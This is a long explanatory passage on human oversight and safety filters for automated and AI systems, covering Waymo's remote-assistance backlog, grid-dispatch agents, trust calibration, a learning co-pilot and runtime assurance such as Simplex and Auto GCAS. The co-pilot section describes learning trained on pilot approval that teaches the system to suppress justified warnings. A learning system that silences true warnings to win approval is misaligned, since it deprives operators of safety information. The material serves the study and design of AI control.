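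For 829 cars, T = 4 and μ = 140, that gives 269 cars waiting about two minutes each, a delay that would probably not have made the news. But according to the letter to Markey, assistants also answer only the types of request they are certified for, and the 70 serve every city. If 20 of them had been available for dark junctions in San Francisco, μ would have been 40, and 669 cars would have waited about 17 minutes each. The total number of assistants is therefore a poor measure of capacity in an emergency.

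A late answer matters only if the car needs it to move. According to the same letter, the cars resolve the vast majority of their questions before an assistant replies, and in those cases a backlog does not delay them. At the dark junctions, however, they waited for an answer. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, told Markey that its safety requirements call for a truck that gets no answer to carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Standing still at a junction was safe for the Waymo car and its passengers, but it held up the ambulance behind them and put the waiting patient at risk.

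Waymo's later changes mostly reduce the number of requests or give earlier warning of a surge, as described above. The company told the city that it now also sorts operational problems by priority. These remedies are better than hiring for the worst day, because staff numbers would have to keep pace with the largest possible emergency, but they depend on someone having anticipated the type of emergency. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that Waymo paused its service there again in 2026 when cars got stuck on flooded streets, a problem that marking a region as blacked out does not address.

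Regulators have so far acted on the hotline. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* requires companies to respond to first responders' calls within 30 seconds, and Digital Policy Alert dates the emergency response provisions to 1 July 2026. The rule doesn't limit how long a car may wait for its own remote assistant. In a report carried by the Cyprus Mail, Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, says the federal government should require backup remote staff for catastrophic failures. She and Koopman also argue that companies should need further permits once their fleets pass a certain size. Before granting these permits, regulators could require a company to show, in an exercise, how long its cars would wait if several hundred of them requested help within a few minutes.

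### Keeping AI agents out of the fastest loops

Designers can also match each controller to the speed of its task. In *A-CPES*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose this for power grids. They consider AI agents built on language models, which accept a goal, plan the steps, call other software and correct themselves. Such an agent could take over work that licensed dispatchers now do by hand, such as deciding what to do when no schedule satisfies all the constraints. More wind and solar power means more frequent rescheduling, and the number of dispatchers cannot grow as fast.

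The proposal keeps the agent out of protection and primary frequency control, which act within milliseconds to seconds. A protection relay has to disconnect a faulty line before the current damages equipment, far sooner than a person could react. Engineers can test a relay against fixed settings, whereas an agent's behaviour depends on its recent inputs and memory. Zhang and colleagues see the agent as useful over minutes to days, where people already make the decisions. They distinguish five arrangements by where the agent's output takes effect without first going through a person.

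| Agent's output takes effect in | Role of the dispatcher | Time scale | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Reads it | Any | Observation |
| Dispatch decisions | Passes or stops every result | Hours to days | Plans for the next day |
| Models and plans | Checks at set stages | Minutes to hours | Rescheduling during the day |
| Equipment | Sets limits; the agent reports if it leaves them | Seconds to minutes | Voltage control, storage |
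| Market commitments | Audits afterwards | Settlement period | Pooling many small producers |

The choice depends on how much information the decision needs from different parts of the system, how hard a mistake is to reverse and how much time the person has. For rescheduling during the day, Zhang and colleagues reject having a dispatcher approve every result, although this looks like the safest option, because the dispatcher would have to digest each result and act on it within a fifteen-minute cycle. If a proper review takes ten minutes, the dispatcher can handle one plan per cycle. Two plans would take twenty minutes, so either a queue would build up or the dispatcher would stop reading the plans properly.

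The fourth arrangement fits less well with the general principle. On a timescale of seconds to minutes, a dispatcher may have no time to judge an unusual case, so safety depends on the limits set in advance and on what the equipment does if nobody responds. Slow agents can also disturb fast loops by changing their targets. Control engineers usually make an outer loop act several times more slowly than the inner loop that follows its targets, so that the inner loop can settle first. An agent that revised a voltage target every few seconds would break that rule if the equipment needed a minute to reach the target.

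The framework is a proposal that has not been tested experimentally, and the few existing prototypes run on simulators. Its most practical suggestion is a drill for the higher levels of autonomy, in which the grid operator periodically disconnects the agent and measures whether the staff on duty can take over within the original time scale. Staff who expect a drill will be more alert than usual, so the drills would probably miss the slowest responses unless some were unannounced and took place on a night shift with other alarms already waiting.

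## How reliance and behaviour change with use

Operators who have worked with a machine for months behave differently from those new to it. They check its output less after a run of good results and more after a failure they notice, and how much they check determines how many of its later errors they catch. Reliance is therefore a variable inside the control loop, and a test of operators on their first day with a machine measures only their initial reliance.

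### What automation leaves to the operator

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes a problem in process plants that contained no AI. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to watch the automatic controller and take over when it fails, but both jobs become harder as the controller improves.

An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly with a few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it oscillate around the target. These skills fade without use, especially the sense of how strongly to act and when. An operator who has only monitored for a year may therefore overcorrect after taking over, and then be unable to tell whether the fault or their own actions are causing the oscillation. Takeovers also tend to happen when the process is behaving oddly, so they require more skill than usual. Operators also need time to understand the current situation.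 Bainbridge mentions manual operators who came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process.

Experiments from around 1950 showed that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. An alarm can replace this watching, but somebody then has to notice when the alarm stops working. Making operators write readings in a log helps little, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. A good controller can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it. A cruise control keeps opening the throttle as an engine loses power, so the driver sees a steady speed until the throttle is fully open.

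Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, because their operators get the least practice on the job. She suggested a short period of manual control in every shift, or simulator sessions where that is impractical. She also reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation of operators would not have.

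### Calibrated trust and appropriate reliance

In *Trust in automation*, a review from the early 2000s, Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. Overtrust exceeds the machine's capabilities, and distrust falls short of them. Both have caused trouble in systems without AI. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when the ship's automated navigation malfunctioned, and it drifted off course until it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills, by contrast, rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

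A person's trust in a system can match its average reliability and still be too high or too low in each condition. Suppose a car's sign reader is right 99% of the time in daylight and 70% of the time in heavy rain at night, and that it reads 90% of its signs in daylight and 10% in such rain. Overall, it is right about 96% of the time. A driver who trusts it at 96% everywhere trusts it slightly too little by day and far too much in the rain. In Lee and See's terms, this driver's trust has poor resolution, because it stays the same when the sign reader's accuracy changes a lot.

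Overtrust takes two forms. Complacent operators check the machine too little because it has usually been right. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* describes the other form, automation bias, as deferring to the machine even when contradictory evidence is available. For example, a complacent driver accepts the speed limit on the display without looking at the road sign, while a driver with automation bias sees 60 on the sign and still accepts the 80 on the display. A reminder to look at the sign would therefore help only the complacent driver.

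Kraus (2019), in *The More You Know*, describes calibrated trust as the state in which trust corresponds exactly to a system's capabilities and performance. Even that does not settle how often an operator should check. If a check always finds an error, it is worthwhile when

probability of error × cost of a missed error > cost of a check.

When 1% of a machine's outputs are wrong, checking them isn't worthwhile if a missed error is 20 times as bad as the effort of a check, but the operator should check every output if a missed error is 1,000 times as bad. The operator's trust is the same and perfectly calibrated in both cases, but the operator should rely on the machine much less in the second. Operators therefore need to know how harmful a mistake would be, as well as how accurate the machine is.

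### A simple model of reliance

Let R be the share of outputs that an operator accepts without checking. A simple model, with invented figures, makes R rise slowly and fall quickly:

after a success: new R = R + 0.05·(1 − R)

after a noticed failure: new R = 0.6·R

An operator who starts at R = 0.5 reaches about 0.96 after fifty successes. One noticed failure cuts this to 0.58, and R needs another 29 successes to return to 0.9. The operator is therefore most careful just after noticing a failure, even if another failure is no more likely then than at any other time.

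Now suppose that failures come at regular intervals, one in every n uses, and that the operator always learns of them eventually, if only from the consequences. R then settles into a repeating cycle. Just before each failure it equals

R = (1 − a) / (1 − 0.6a), where a = 0.95ⁿ⁻¹.

| Failures | Chance that the operator checks the failed output | Errors missed per 1,000 uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 41% | 59 |
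| 1 in 20 | 20% | 40 |
| 1 in 50 | 3.4% | 19 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.25% | 10 |

Operators' checking is weakest on the machines that fail least often. More reliable machines still let fewer errors through, but the gain is smaller than their failure rates suggest. Between the first row and the last, failures become ten times rarer, but missed errors become only six times rarer. Relying on the operator as well is dangerous. A safety assessment that assumed operators catch 80% of the last machine's errors would predict 2 missed errors per 1,000 uses, but the model gives 10.

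The problem is worse if operators learn of a failure only by checking, because unnoticed failures then count as successes and raise R further. After the first fifty successes, the operator checks 3.8% of outputs, and that share shrinks by a twentieth with each use. On average, the operator will make less than one further check over all future uses. If one output in 100 is wrong, the chance that the operator ever notices another failure is under 1%. Rules, habits and alarms keep real operators from giving up checking so completely, but many work in places where nobody tells them about the errors they missed.

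Inserting fake failures would make operators check more often. In the model, increasing failures from one in 100 to one in 20 raises the rate of checking from 0.25% to 20%. Bainbridge thought inserting fake failures was a mistake because operators would stop trusting the computer, and in the model they check more only because they trust it less. Airport security handles this problem better. Software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of bags and then tells the screener that each was a test, so the screener learns about their own attention and has no reason to trust the scanner less.

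### Estimating trust while the loop runs

A machine could also estimate how much its operator relies on it and change what it displays. Kazuo Okamura and Seiji Yamada tested this in a 2020 online experiment in which 116 people used a simulated drone to look for potholes. Participants could leave the inspection to the drone, whose reliability varied with the weather, or do it themselves. The software compared their choices with the drone's reliability and displayed a cue when they seemed to rely on it inappropriately. Simple cues significantly improved how well trust matched the drone's reliability among participants who had been trusting it too much.

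*CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) builds a more elaborate estimator into a chatbot. After each step, it computes two numbers between 0 and 1. H estimates the person's trust, with about 85% of the weight on whether they accept the chatbot's answers and the rest on their own ratings. M estimates how far the chatbot deserves trust. If H exceeds M by more than a threshold of 0.06 to 0.08, the display shows a prompt to verify the output, and the software can instruct the language model to explain its limits.

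Fifteen people used the chatbot for hiring, financial or legal tasks, which produced 144 steps. A hidden observer planted flaws in some answers and entered the evidence for M by hand. In one legal session, a planted flaw lowered M from 0.73 to 0.49. H stayed at 0.88 for that step because the participant had not yet seen the answer, then dropped to 0.65 at the next. Such a clear reaction was unusual, and in 16 of 25 cases H did not change at all after the chatbot got worse.

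The display's written warning on its own left H unchanged in 21 of the 26 steps where people appeared to trust the chatbot too much. Correcting the answer raised M and so narrowed the gap between H and M in all six cases of overtrust. Supplementary explanations narrowed it in only one of four cases. In the other three they raised H, which is the wrong direction for people who already trust too much, although Ding and colleagues had planned to use explanations for this group. The numbers are very small and the study was not designed to show cause, but the result agrees with the pooled experiments described earlier, in which explanations did little to improve joint decisions.

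M, the value assumed for the machine's reliability, is the weak point of any such scheme. In this chatbot it started at 0.925, the language model's score on a general knowledge test, so the person appeared to trust too little at the start of every session. The message for that state tells people that the system performs well and that they can rely on it. In a car, the same rule would encourage a new driver to relax before there was any evidence of how the car performs on that road. Okamura and Yamada avoided this problem because they set the drone's reliability themselves. In service, nobody knows exactly how reliable a machine is in the present conditions, and an estimator with a wrong M will encourage the operator to rely on the machine too much or too little.

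H is also ambiguous. The overloaded nurse mentioned earlier, who accepts recommendations from a device she distrusts, would have a high H, but she needs help with her workload rather than a warning about the device.

### Does more automation make failures worse?

Many researchers expect that the more a machine does, the better things go while it works and the worse they go when it fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues, which pooled 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. A machine ranked higher if it did more within a stage of the work or covered later stages. The stages, in order, were gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

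For each experiment, the analysis computed Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how consistently a result rises or falls with the degree of automation. With more automation, performance tended to improve while the automation worked (average tau 0.51) but worsen when it broke down and people had to do the task by hand (−0.34). Awareness of the situation also tended to fall (−0.29). These declines were most likely to appear when a machine went from analysing information to choosing actions, as when the sign reader goes from displaying a speed limit to setting the speed.

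Tau shows the direction of an effect but gives little information about its size. The result for breakdowns was also not especially strong (one-sided p = 0.031).

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning doubt that the effect carries over to real control rooms. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), they traced their disillusionment to simulator studies at the Halden Reactor Project, a nuclear research programme in Norway. They then tested the trade-off with expert operators doing realistic tasks in a full-scope nuclear power plant simulator, and reported in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019) that they found no sign of it. In an earlier exchange about levels of automation, they had accepted that the meta-analysis used reasonable criteria to select studies, but argued that the make-up of those 18 studies does not support conclusions about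 complex work.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied to the 2019 paper in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. As the title suggests, they do not think the simulator experiment could have refuted the trade-off. Expert crews are scarce, so experiments in this field tend to be small, and finding no effect is hard to interpret. For example, a higher degree of automation might double the chance of missing a fault from 20% to 40%. With ten crews at each of two degrees, there would still be a more than one in five chance that the crews with more automation missed no more faults than the others.

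*Impact of Automation* (Balfe), a study of rail signalling, found that workload fell as automation increased, even during disruptions, and that performance varied least between people at the highest level of automation. This is not direct evidence against the trade-off, because a disruption to train traffic is not a failure of the automation. Automation also does not always reduce workload. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior, and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) pooled 41 studies with 1,482 participants and found no significant difference in mental workload with partial automation, perhaps because those drivers still have to watch the road.

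The evidence is not strong enough for a designer to assume that the trade-off will occur or that it won't. The laboratory experiments make it likely enough to test for, while the control-room results suggest that experienced crews may sometimes avoid it. A company could settle the question for its own loop by running the simulated-failure sessions described earlier at each degree of automation it is considering.

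Better displays may not remove the risk either. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports that operators benefited from seeing the automation's activity when the automation controlled individual components. A third experiment did not find the same benefit for automation that carried out procedures. An AI module that plans and executes a sequence of steps more closely resembles procedure automation, so designers should not assume that transparency will help its operators.

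### Skill loss with AI assistance

Evidence that AI assistance weakens skills has begun to appear in medicine. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI aid that marks possible growths on the colonoscopy video while the doctor examines the bowel. They compared examinations done without the aid in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after.

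That is a large drop for experienced doctors in so short a time. However, the study was observational, and a change in the patients or the workload could explain part of the drop. The study also cannot distinguish lost skill from lost attention. A doctor used to on-screen markers may search less thoroughly without them, and could recover quickly once she noticed this.

Bainbridge worried that the next generation might never acquire some skills. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 software developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without an AI assistant. Those with the assistant scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the others. A single programming session is very different from flying an aircraft, but because the experiment was randomised, it gives firmer evidence of cause than the colonoscopy study.

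An assumption about a control loop, such as "the pilot will recover the aircraft", can therefore be true at certification but no longer true three years later. Neogi and colleagues warn that safety analysts may not be able to count on the pilot to deal with a failure if her skills have degraded too far for the response to work. A drill with the automation switched off, like the one proposed for grid dispatchers, could show whether the assumption still holds.

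### A co-pilot that learned when to warn

Machines can adapt to people as well. *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* (Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues, 2021) describes a NASA-funded software co-pilot for air taxis. It helps prepare take-offs and landings and responds to an unreliable sensor or an aborted landing, while the pilot makes the final decision. A later version learned which warnings its pilot wanted.

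*Design and Validation of Learning Aware HMI For Learning-Enabled Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Ganeriwala, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes a software co-pilot that learns when to warn the pilot. It compares the aircraft's position estimates from GPS, a laser scanner and an inertial unit that tracks the aircraft's motion, then sorts any disagreement into one of four ranges. It never warns in the normal range and always warns in the safety range. In the two ranges between, it learns whether to warn through reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and comes to prefer those that earn rewards. Each decision earned +1 if it matched the pilot's preference and −1 if it did not. The pilot in these trials was a script with fixed preferences, which made the learning easy to measure but left out how a real pilot changes.

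Neogi and colleagues ran 50 trials. After about 35, the score for the rule that issues a warning had settled near 1.70 and the score for the rule against warning near −1.60. They had no principled way to decide when training was complete, so they watched the scores until these stopped changing. They call the decision to end training "more an art than a science". The result also depended on the initial values, so different choices could produce co-pilots with different warning thresholds. A certifying authority would have trouble with this, because two aircraft of the same type could warn their pilots at different points without anyone intending it.

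False alarms fell when the co-pilot learned separate preferences for different error signals, so that one could not interfere with another, and different tolerances for different phases of flight. Neogi and colleagues give no false alarm rates. The accuracy of the learning is also hard to judge from Ganeriwala and colleagues, who list one set of pilot preferences for the three sensors but then describe a scripted pilot with a different set.

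Specific preferences also need more data. Three sensors with two ranges each make six preferences, and separating three phases of flight makes 18. If each preference needed 35 trials, the co-pilot would need 630 trials in total. A simulator can supply these in an afternoon. In service, if one such disagreement occurred every ten flights, collecting 630 trials would take 6,300 flights, and the aircraft would have had many pilots by then.

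A more serious problem is that the reward depends on the pilot's opinion of the warning and not on whether the sensor was faulty. Suppose that 30% of the warnings in one range concern real faults and that a pilot accepts exactly those. The average reward for warning is then

0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (−1) = −0.4,

so the co-pilot learns to stay silent, although nearly a third of its warnings were justified. A complacent pilot who waves most warnings away would teach it silence even faster. She would then see fewer signs of trouble and rely on the sensors still more. The scripted pilot could at least reward or punish silence, but a real one cannot react to a warning she never received, so the co-pilot would have little reason to start warning again.

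The fixed safety range limits the damage, because dismissing its warnings never switches them off. The display also helps by colouring each range red or green according to whether the co-pilot has learned to warn there, so a pilot can see in advance where it will not warn. As a further safeguard, the reward could depend on how well past warnings matched the sensor faults that maintenance staff later found, as well as on the pilot's reaction at the time.

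## Safety filters that check commands before they take effect

A safety filter sits between a complex controller, such as an AI module, and the controlled process. It changes only those commands that would make a later safety violation unavoidable, much as the co-pilot's fixed safety range limited the effects of bad learning. Engineers can often keep the filter simple enough to verify even when they cannot verify the AI module. If the filter were perfect, the AI module's quality would affect the loop's performance but not its safety.

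### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the Simplex architecture in the 1990s so that engineers could try new control software on a running process. It pairs a complex controller, which does the work, with a simple backup controller that engineers have verified. A monitor decides which of them is in command. In each control cycle:

1. The complex controller proposes a command.
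2. The monitor predicts every state the process could be in at the end of the cycle if that command took effect, allowing for errors in the measurements and the model.
3. It checks whether the backup could keep the process within its limits from all of those states. A state that passes this check is called recoverable.
4. If all of them are recoverable, the command goes through. Otherwise the backup takes over at once.
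5. The complex controller regains command only when the process is well inside the recoverable region, so that control does not flip back and forth.

The safety argument works one cycle at a time. If the process starts in a recoverable state, every command that goes through leads to another recoverable state, and the backup always takes over while it can still succeed. The argument does not depend on how the complex controller chooses its commands, so that controller could be a neural network or even a random number generator.

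Engineers call this wider family of designs runtime assurance because the checks happen while the system runs. Schöning and Westerkamp (2023), in *AI-in-the-Loop*, describe a variant in which a conventional controller computes each command and the AI may only adjust it within fixed limits. This needs no switching, but it restricts the AI even when there is no danger. The limits must remain safe even if the AI adjusts commands in the same direction for hours. If an AI may raise an insulin pump's rate by 10%, the extra insulin could add up to a harmful amount overnight even if each dose is harmless.

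### Control barrier functions

Simplex replaces the whole command when it intervenes. A control barrier function allows smaller corrections. The designer chooses a function h of the process state x so that h(x) ≥ 0 describes the safe set, the states in which the process should remain. The filter then accepts only commands that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −γ·h,

where γ is a positive number chosen by the designer. When h is large, it may fall quickly. As it approaches zero it must fall more and more slowly, and at zero it may not fall at all. A process that starts with h ≥ 0 therefore never leaves the safe set, provided that some available command always satisfies the condition.

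Among the permitted commands, the filter picks the one nearest to the request:

choose u to minimise (u − u_requested)², subject to dh/dt ≥ −γ·h.

A request that already satisfies the condition passes unchanged.

For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, let d be the distance in metres, v the speed, b the strongest braking available and τ the time the backup needs to react. A suitable function is

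h = d − v·τ − v²/(2b),

which is the distance left over after reacting and braking to a stop. The distance alone would be a poor choice for h, because it stays positive until the moment of impact, when braking no longer helps. If the requested acceleration is a, then d changes at the rate −v and v at the rate a, so the condition becomes

a ≤ (γ·h − v) / (τ + v/b).

At 20 m/s (72 km/h), with b = 5 m/s² and τ = 0.2 s, this gives the following limits:

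| Distance to obstacle | h | Highest permitted acceleration, γ = 0.5 | Highest permitted acceleration, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 104 m | 60 m | 2.4 m/s² | No practical limit |
| 64 m | 20 m | −2.4 m/s² | 4.8 m/s² |
| 44 m | 0 m | −4.8 m/s² | −4.8 m/s² |

Suppose the AI module commands an acceleration of 1 m/s² at 64 metres. With γ = 0.5, the filter makes the car brake at 2.4 m/s² instead. It would not change a command to brake at 3 m/s². With a larger γ, the filter intervenes later but corrects more sharply. It never requires more than the 5 m/s² of braking that the brakes can supply.

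### Who supplies the backup

The reaction time τ depends on who or what does the braking. A car travelling at 20 m/s needs 40 metres to brake. With an automatic backup that reacts in 0.2 seconds, the car travels 4 metres before braking starts, so it stops within 44 metres. With a human backup who needs 3 seconds to react, it travels 60 metres before braking starts and needs 100 metres to stop. If the car's sensors detect obstacles at 100 metres, the automatic backup would allow a speed of about 110 km/h, but the human backup only 72 km/h.

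Three seconds is also close to the average takeover time in experiments, so many drivers would need longer. A driver who took ten seconds would need 240 metres. A guarantee that relies on a human backup is therefore statistical, even if the mathematics is rigorous, because it depends on how many drivers take over in time.

The 100-metre figure also depends on the car holding its speed while the driver reacts. If the AI module accelerated the car at 2 m/s² during those three seconds, the car would need 137 metres. A filter that relies on a person should therefore at least stop the module from accelerating as soon as the filter alerts that person.

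### Adding the person to the state

The braking example treats the driver only as a delay, but drivers also steer, brake and misunderstand what the car is doing. Bajcsy and Fisac extend the filter to cover such behaviour. Their state combines the state of the world, the AI's internal state and the person's internal state, which includes beliefs and intentions. These parts change together, as the person and the AI both act on the world and what they observe changes what they do next.

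The AI cannot directly observe the person's internal state, so it keeps a set of actions that the person might conceivably take in the current situation, which Bajcsy and Fisac call allowable actions. If a driver may wrongly believe that the cruise control is on, the set should include doing nothing as the car approaches a queue of traffic.

They then treat safety as a game against a virtual adversary, who picks the most harmful allowable action at each step. Let ℓ be a safety margin that is negative whenever the AI judges that a failure may have occurred. The value of a state z is

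V(z) = the largest, over AI strategies, of the smallest value that ℓ ever reaches against the adversary.

If V(z) ≥ 0, the AI has at least one strategy that avoids failure whatever the person does within the allowable set. The filter needs a fallback strategy, a monitor that predicts whether the fallback would still work after the proposed action, and a rule for replacing actions that fail the check. Simplex divides the work in the same way, but here the prediction also includes a person.

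Bajcsy and Fisac prove that if the monitor finds the starting state safe, the system stays out of the failure set under any AI task strategy and any allowable human behaviour. The fallback need not be optimal, but a poor one makes the filter intervene more often because fewer states are safe to enter.

The guarantee covers only failures that the AI's internal state registers as failures, so it does not cover a real injury that the AI fails to register. Bajcsy and Fisac suggest several ways to specify failures, including rules set by designers, feedback from the individual user and the common sense a language model picks up in training. As anecdotal evidence for the last of these, they report that GPT-4, when asked about a conversation in which a child made popcorn in a microwave, listed the bowl's material, trapped steam and the long cooking time as possible causes of harm. Finding hazards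 when prompted is easier than noticing them unprompted in a running loop.

#### Pessimism and usefulness

The more actions a filter must guard against, the fewer states are safe. Suppose a car's filter assumes that a person at the kerb could be in the road at any moment. With the automatic backup above, the car could drive at most 33 km/h when it is 10 metres from the person, 13 km/h at 2 metres and close to zero as it passes them, so it would have to slow to a crawl at every bus stop where people are waiting. A filter that assumes people at the kerb stay there lets the car drive normally, but its guarantee doesn't cover a person who steps out.

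Bajcsy and Fisac want predictive models to choose the set according to the situation. The filter could then assume little about a child chasing a ball and more about an adult who is standing still and looking at the car. This makes the guarantee depend on the model that distinguishes the two. Because such models are learned, Bajcsy and Fisac expect only statistical assurances for the foreseeable future. Traditional certificates are stronger because they rule out failure completely if their stated assumptions hold.

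#### Later implementations

When Bajcsy and Fisac wrote, engineers had built safety filters only for physical systems they could describe with a few quantities, such as position and speed. Kensuke Nakamura, Lasse Peters and Bajcsy (2025) built one that works from camera images. It learns a compressed model of the scene and uses that model to compute which states lead to failure. In their experiments, the filter kept a robot arm from spilling the contents of a bag, a failure that would be very hard to write as a formula. It could also filter the commands of a person operating the arm remotely.

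Ravi Pandya and colleagues (2025), including Bajcsy and Fisac, applied the idea to language-model agents in simulated driving and online shopping. Their filter replaces a risky action with a safer one instead of refusing to act, which matters in a moving car, where doing nothing may cause a crash. Both projects show that the method can run outside textbook physics, but neither shows how well a model of allowable behaviour works in real operation with many different people.

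### A fielded filter that overrides pilots

Since 2014, the US Air Force has used a safety filter that can override pilots and contains no AI. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control of an F-16 that is about to hit the ground. It exists because pilots sometimes fly undamaged aircraft into terrain after losing consciousness under high acceleration or losing their sense of which way is up. Warnings had not solved the problem, since an unconscious pilot cannot respond to them. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes test crews meeting a pilot the system saved, a trainee from an allied country who had passed out in flight.

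The system repeatedly predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with stored terrain data. If any further delay would leave too little room for an escape manoeuvre to clear the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 G, five times the acceleration of gravity. It then returns control to the pilot. This design resembles Simplex, with a pilot in place of the complex controller and a fixed manoeuvre as the backup.

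#### How the designers limited nuisance activations

Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, list three design principles for Auto GCAS in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the mission and avoid collisions. Avoiding collisions is the system's purpose, but it comes last because pilots can switch the system off and lose its protection.

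To find out what pilots would accept, the designers had them fly towards terrain and pull up when they reached their own limit of comfort. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which helped show whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they meant to. The system has to act within the "nuisance budget", which is the time between when a pull-up stops being a nuisance and the last moment when a full-strength pull-up would just clear the ground. Earlier designs had used height above the ground, which is less informative than time because 300 metres may be ample in level flight but too little in a steep dive.

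*Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (2025) turns this into a mathematical test. An activation is free of nuisance only if at least one control input reaches its maximum before the closest point of approach, because otherwise the system could have waited. By that standard, the barrier filter for the car is a nuisance when γ = 0.5, because it starts braking gently while the driver could still safely continue. Passengers may prefer gentle braking, but a fighter pilot on a low attack run needs the system not to intervene until the last moment.

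Two other features helped pilots accept the system. A pair of chevrons on the head-up display move toward each other as an activation approaches, so pilots usually have warning, and the pull-up resembles the one they learn in training. In interviews with 15 test pilots, Lyons and colleagues found that avoiding false alarms mattered most for trust. They also saw a risk that a pilot could use the chevrons to fly closer to the ground than before. Auto GCAS's designers had assumed that pilots would fly as they had without it.

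According to Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe*, a test programme in 2010 carried out more than 2,000 automatic recoveries, and engineers later adjusted the predictions, manoeuvres and height margins to reduce nuisance activations further. A former test pilot quoted by Fighter Sweep, an aviation website, recalled three nuisance activations in 1,000 flying hours. This figure is informal, and a test squadron's flying is not typical. At that rate, a fleet would have 11 nuisance activations in under 4,000 hours, whereas the Air Force needed years to record 11 saves. Most of the activations a pilot sees may therefore be unnecessary, even with a good filter.

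#### Whether the pilot can override it

The test team at first let pilots override every recovery. NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, quotes Mark Skoog, who worked on the programme, as saying that a 0.3-second override could make the aircraft lose hundreds of feet of height. A disoriented pilot is likely to push the wrong way, so full override removes protection in the situation the system is meant for.

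In *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification*, LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024) propose a civil version for small private aircraft. They require that the pilot be able to disconnect it immediately, because a false activation could itself cause a crash. They also recommend sending its commands through the ordinary autopilot, which limits how sharply the aircraft can respond. A faulty filter could still command a climb at the wrong time, but it could not move the controls to their limits.

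LeClair and colleagues flew 53 test flights totaling 61 hours. They report few nuisances, successful recoveries in re-created accidents, and critical deficiencies in the software. Sixty-one hours is far too short to establish the rate of a rare failure.

#### The record in service

In a 2021 article, the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) reported that the automatic ground collision avoidance system had saved 10 aircraft and 11 pilots. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* now gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. *Auto GCAS*, from the manufacturer Lockheed Martin, gives higher figures of 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. The head of the company's Israeli branch repeated those numbers as a minimum in December 2026, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). The Mobility Forum's *Software Saves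 Lives* (2022) quotes an official who spoke of 15 people, but gives the same 11 F-16s as AFRL.

Counting a save requires judging that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed. That is easy when the pilot was unconscious in a dive, but harder when the pilot might have pulled up a second later. The published totals also leave out flying hours, nuisance activations and accidents that the system failed to prevent. The laboratory says the system can prevent 98% of F-16 crashes of this type, but Lyons and colleagues describe that figure as a design goal based on past accidents.

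The armed forces evidently find the record convincing. Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) reports that the Air Force is expanding and upgrading the system, and Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the Navy will begin fitting it to two of its jet types.

### Does a filter make the AI's quality irrelevant?

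Mathematically, any AI module can sit behind the filter, but only while the filter's assumptions hold. If the car's distance sensor reads 10 metres too long, for example, the automatic backup starts to act when the obstacle is 34 metres away instead of 44, and the car hits it at 36 km/h. A designer who knows that the error never exceeds 10 metres can subtract 10 metres from every reading, though the backup will then intervene earlier. Such a margin does not help if rain leaves the radar unable to detect anything.

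Auto GCAS also depends on the data it receives. A former F-16 instructor quoted in NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) points out that the system cannot act if the mission computer that supplies its data has failed. A false reading can also make an automatic system intervene when nothing is wrong, as in the 737 MAX accidents.

The filter also needs a correct model of the physics. On a wet road the brakes might manage only 3 m/s² instead of 5. The car would then need 71 metres to stop, and if the filter waited until 44 metres to brake, the car would hit the obstacle at about 45 km/h. Always assuming a wet road would avoid this, but drivers on dry roads would find the filter intrusive and might turn it off.

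A filter protects only against the hazards in its specification. Auto GCAS predicts collisions with the ground but not with other aircraft, so the Air Force developed a separate system for those. According to Air Combat Command, it then began to combine the two. Combining them is harder than running them side by side, because pulling up to avoid a hill could put the aircraft in another's path. Similarly, a car's filter that considers only the road ahead may brake hard when a lorry is close behind.

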